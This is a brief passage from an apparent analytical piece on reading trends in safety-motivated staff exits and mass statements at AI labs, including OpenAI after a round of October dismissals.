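Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements between 2023 and September 2026, but what counts as notable depends on how much attention the public is paying. If OpenAI's staff raised fewer objections after the October dismissals, it could be because the dismissals frightened them or because they had no complaints left.
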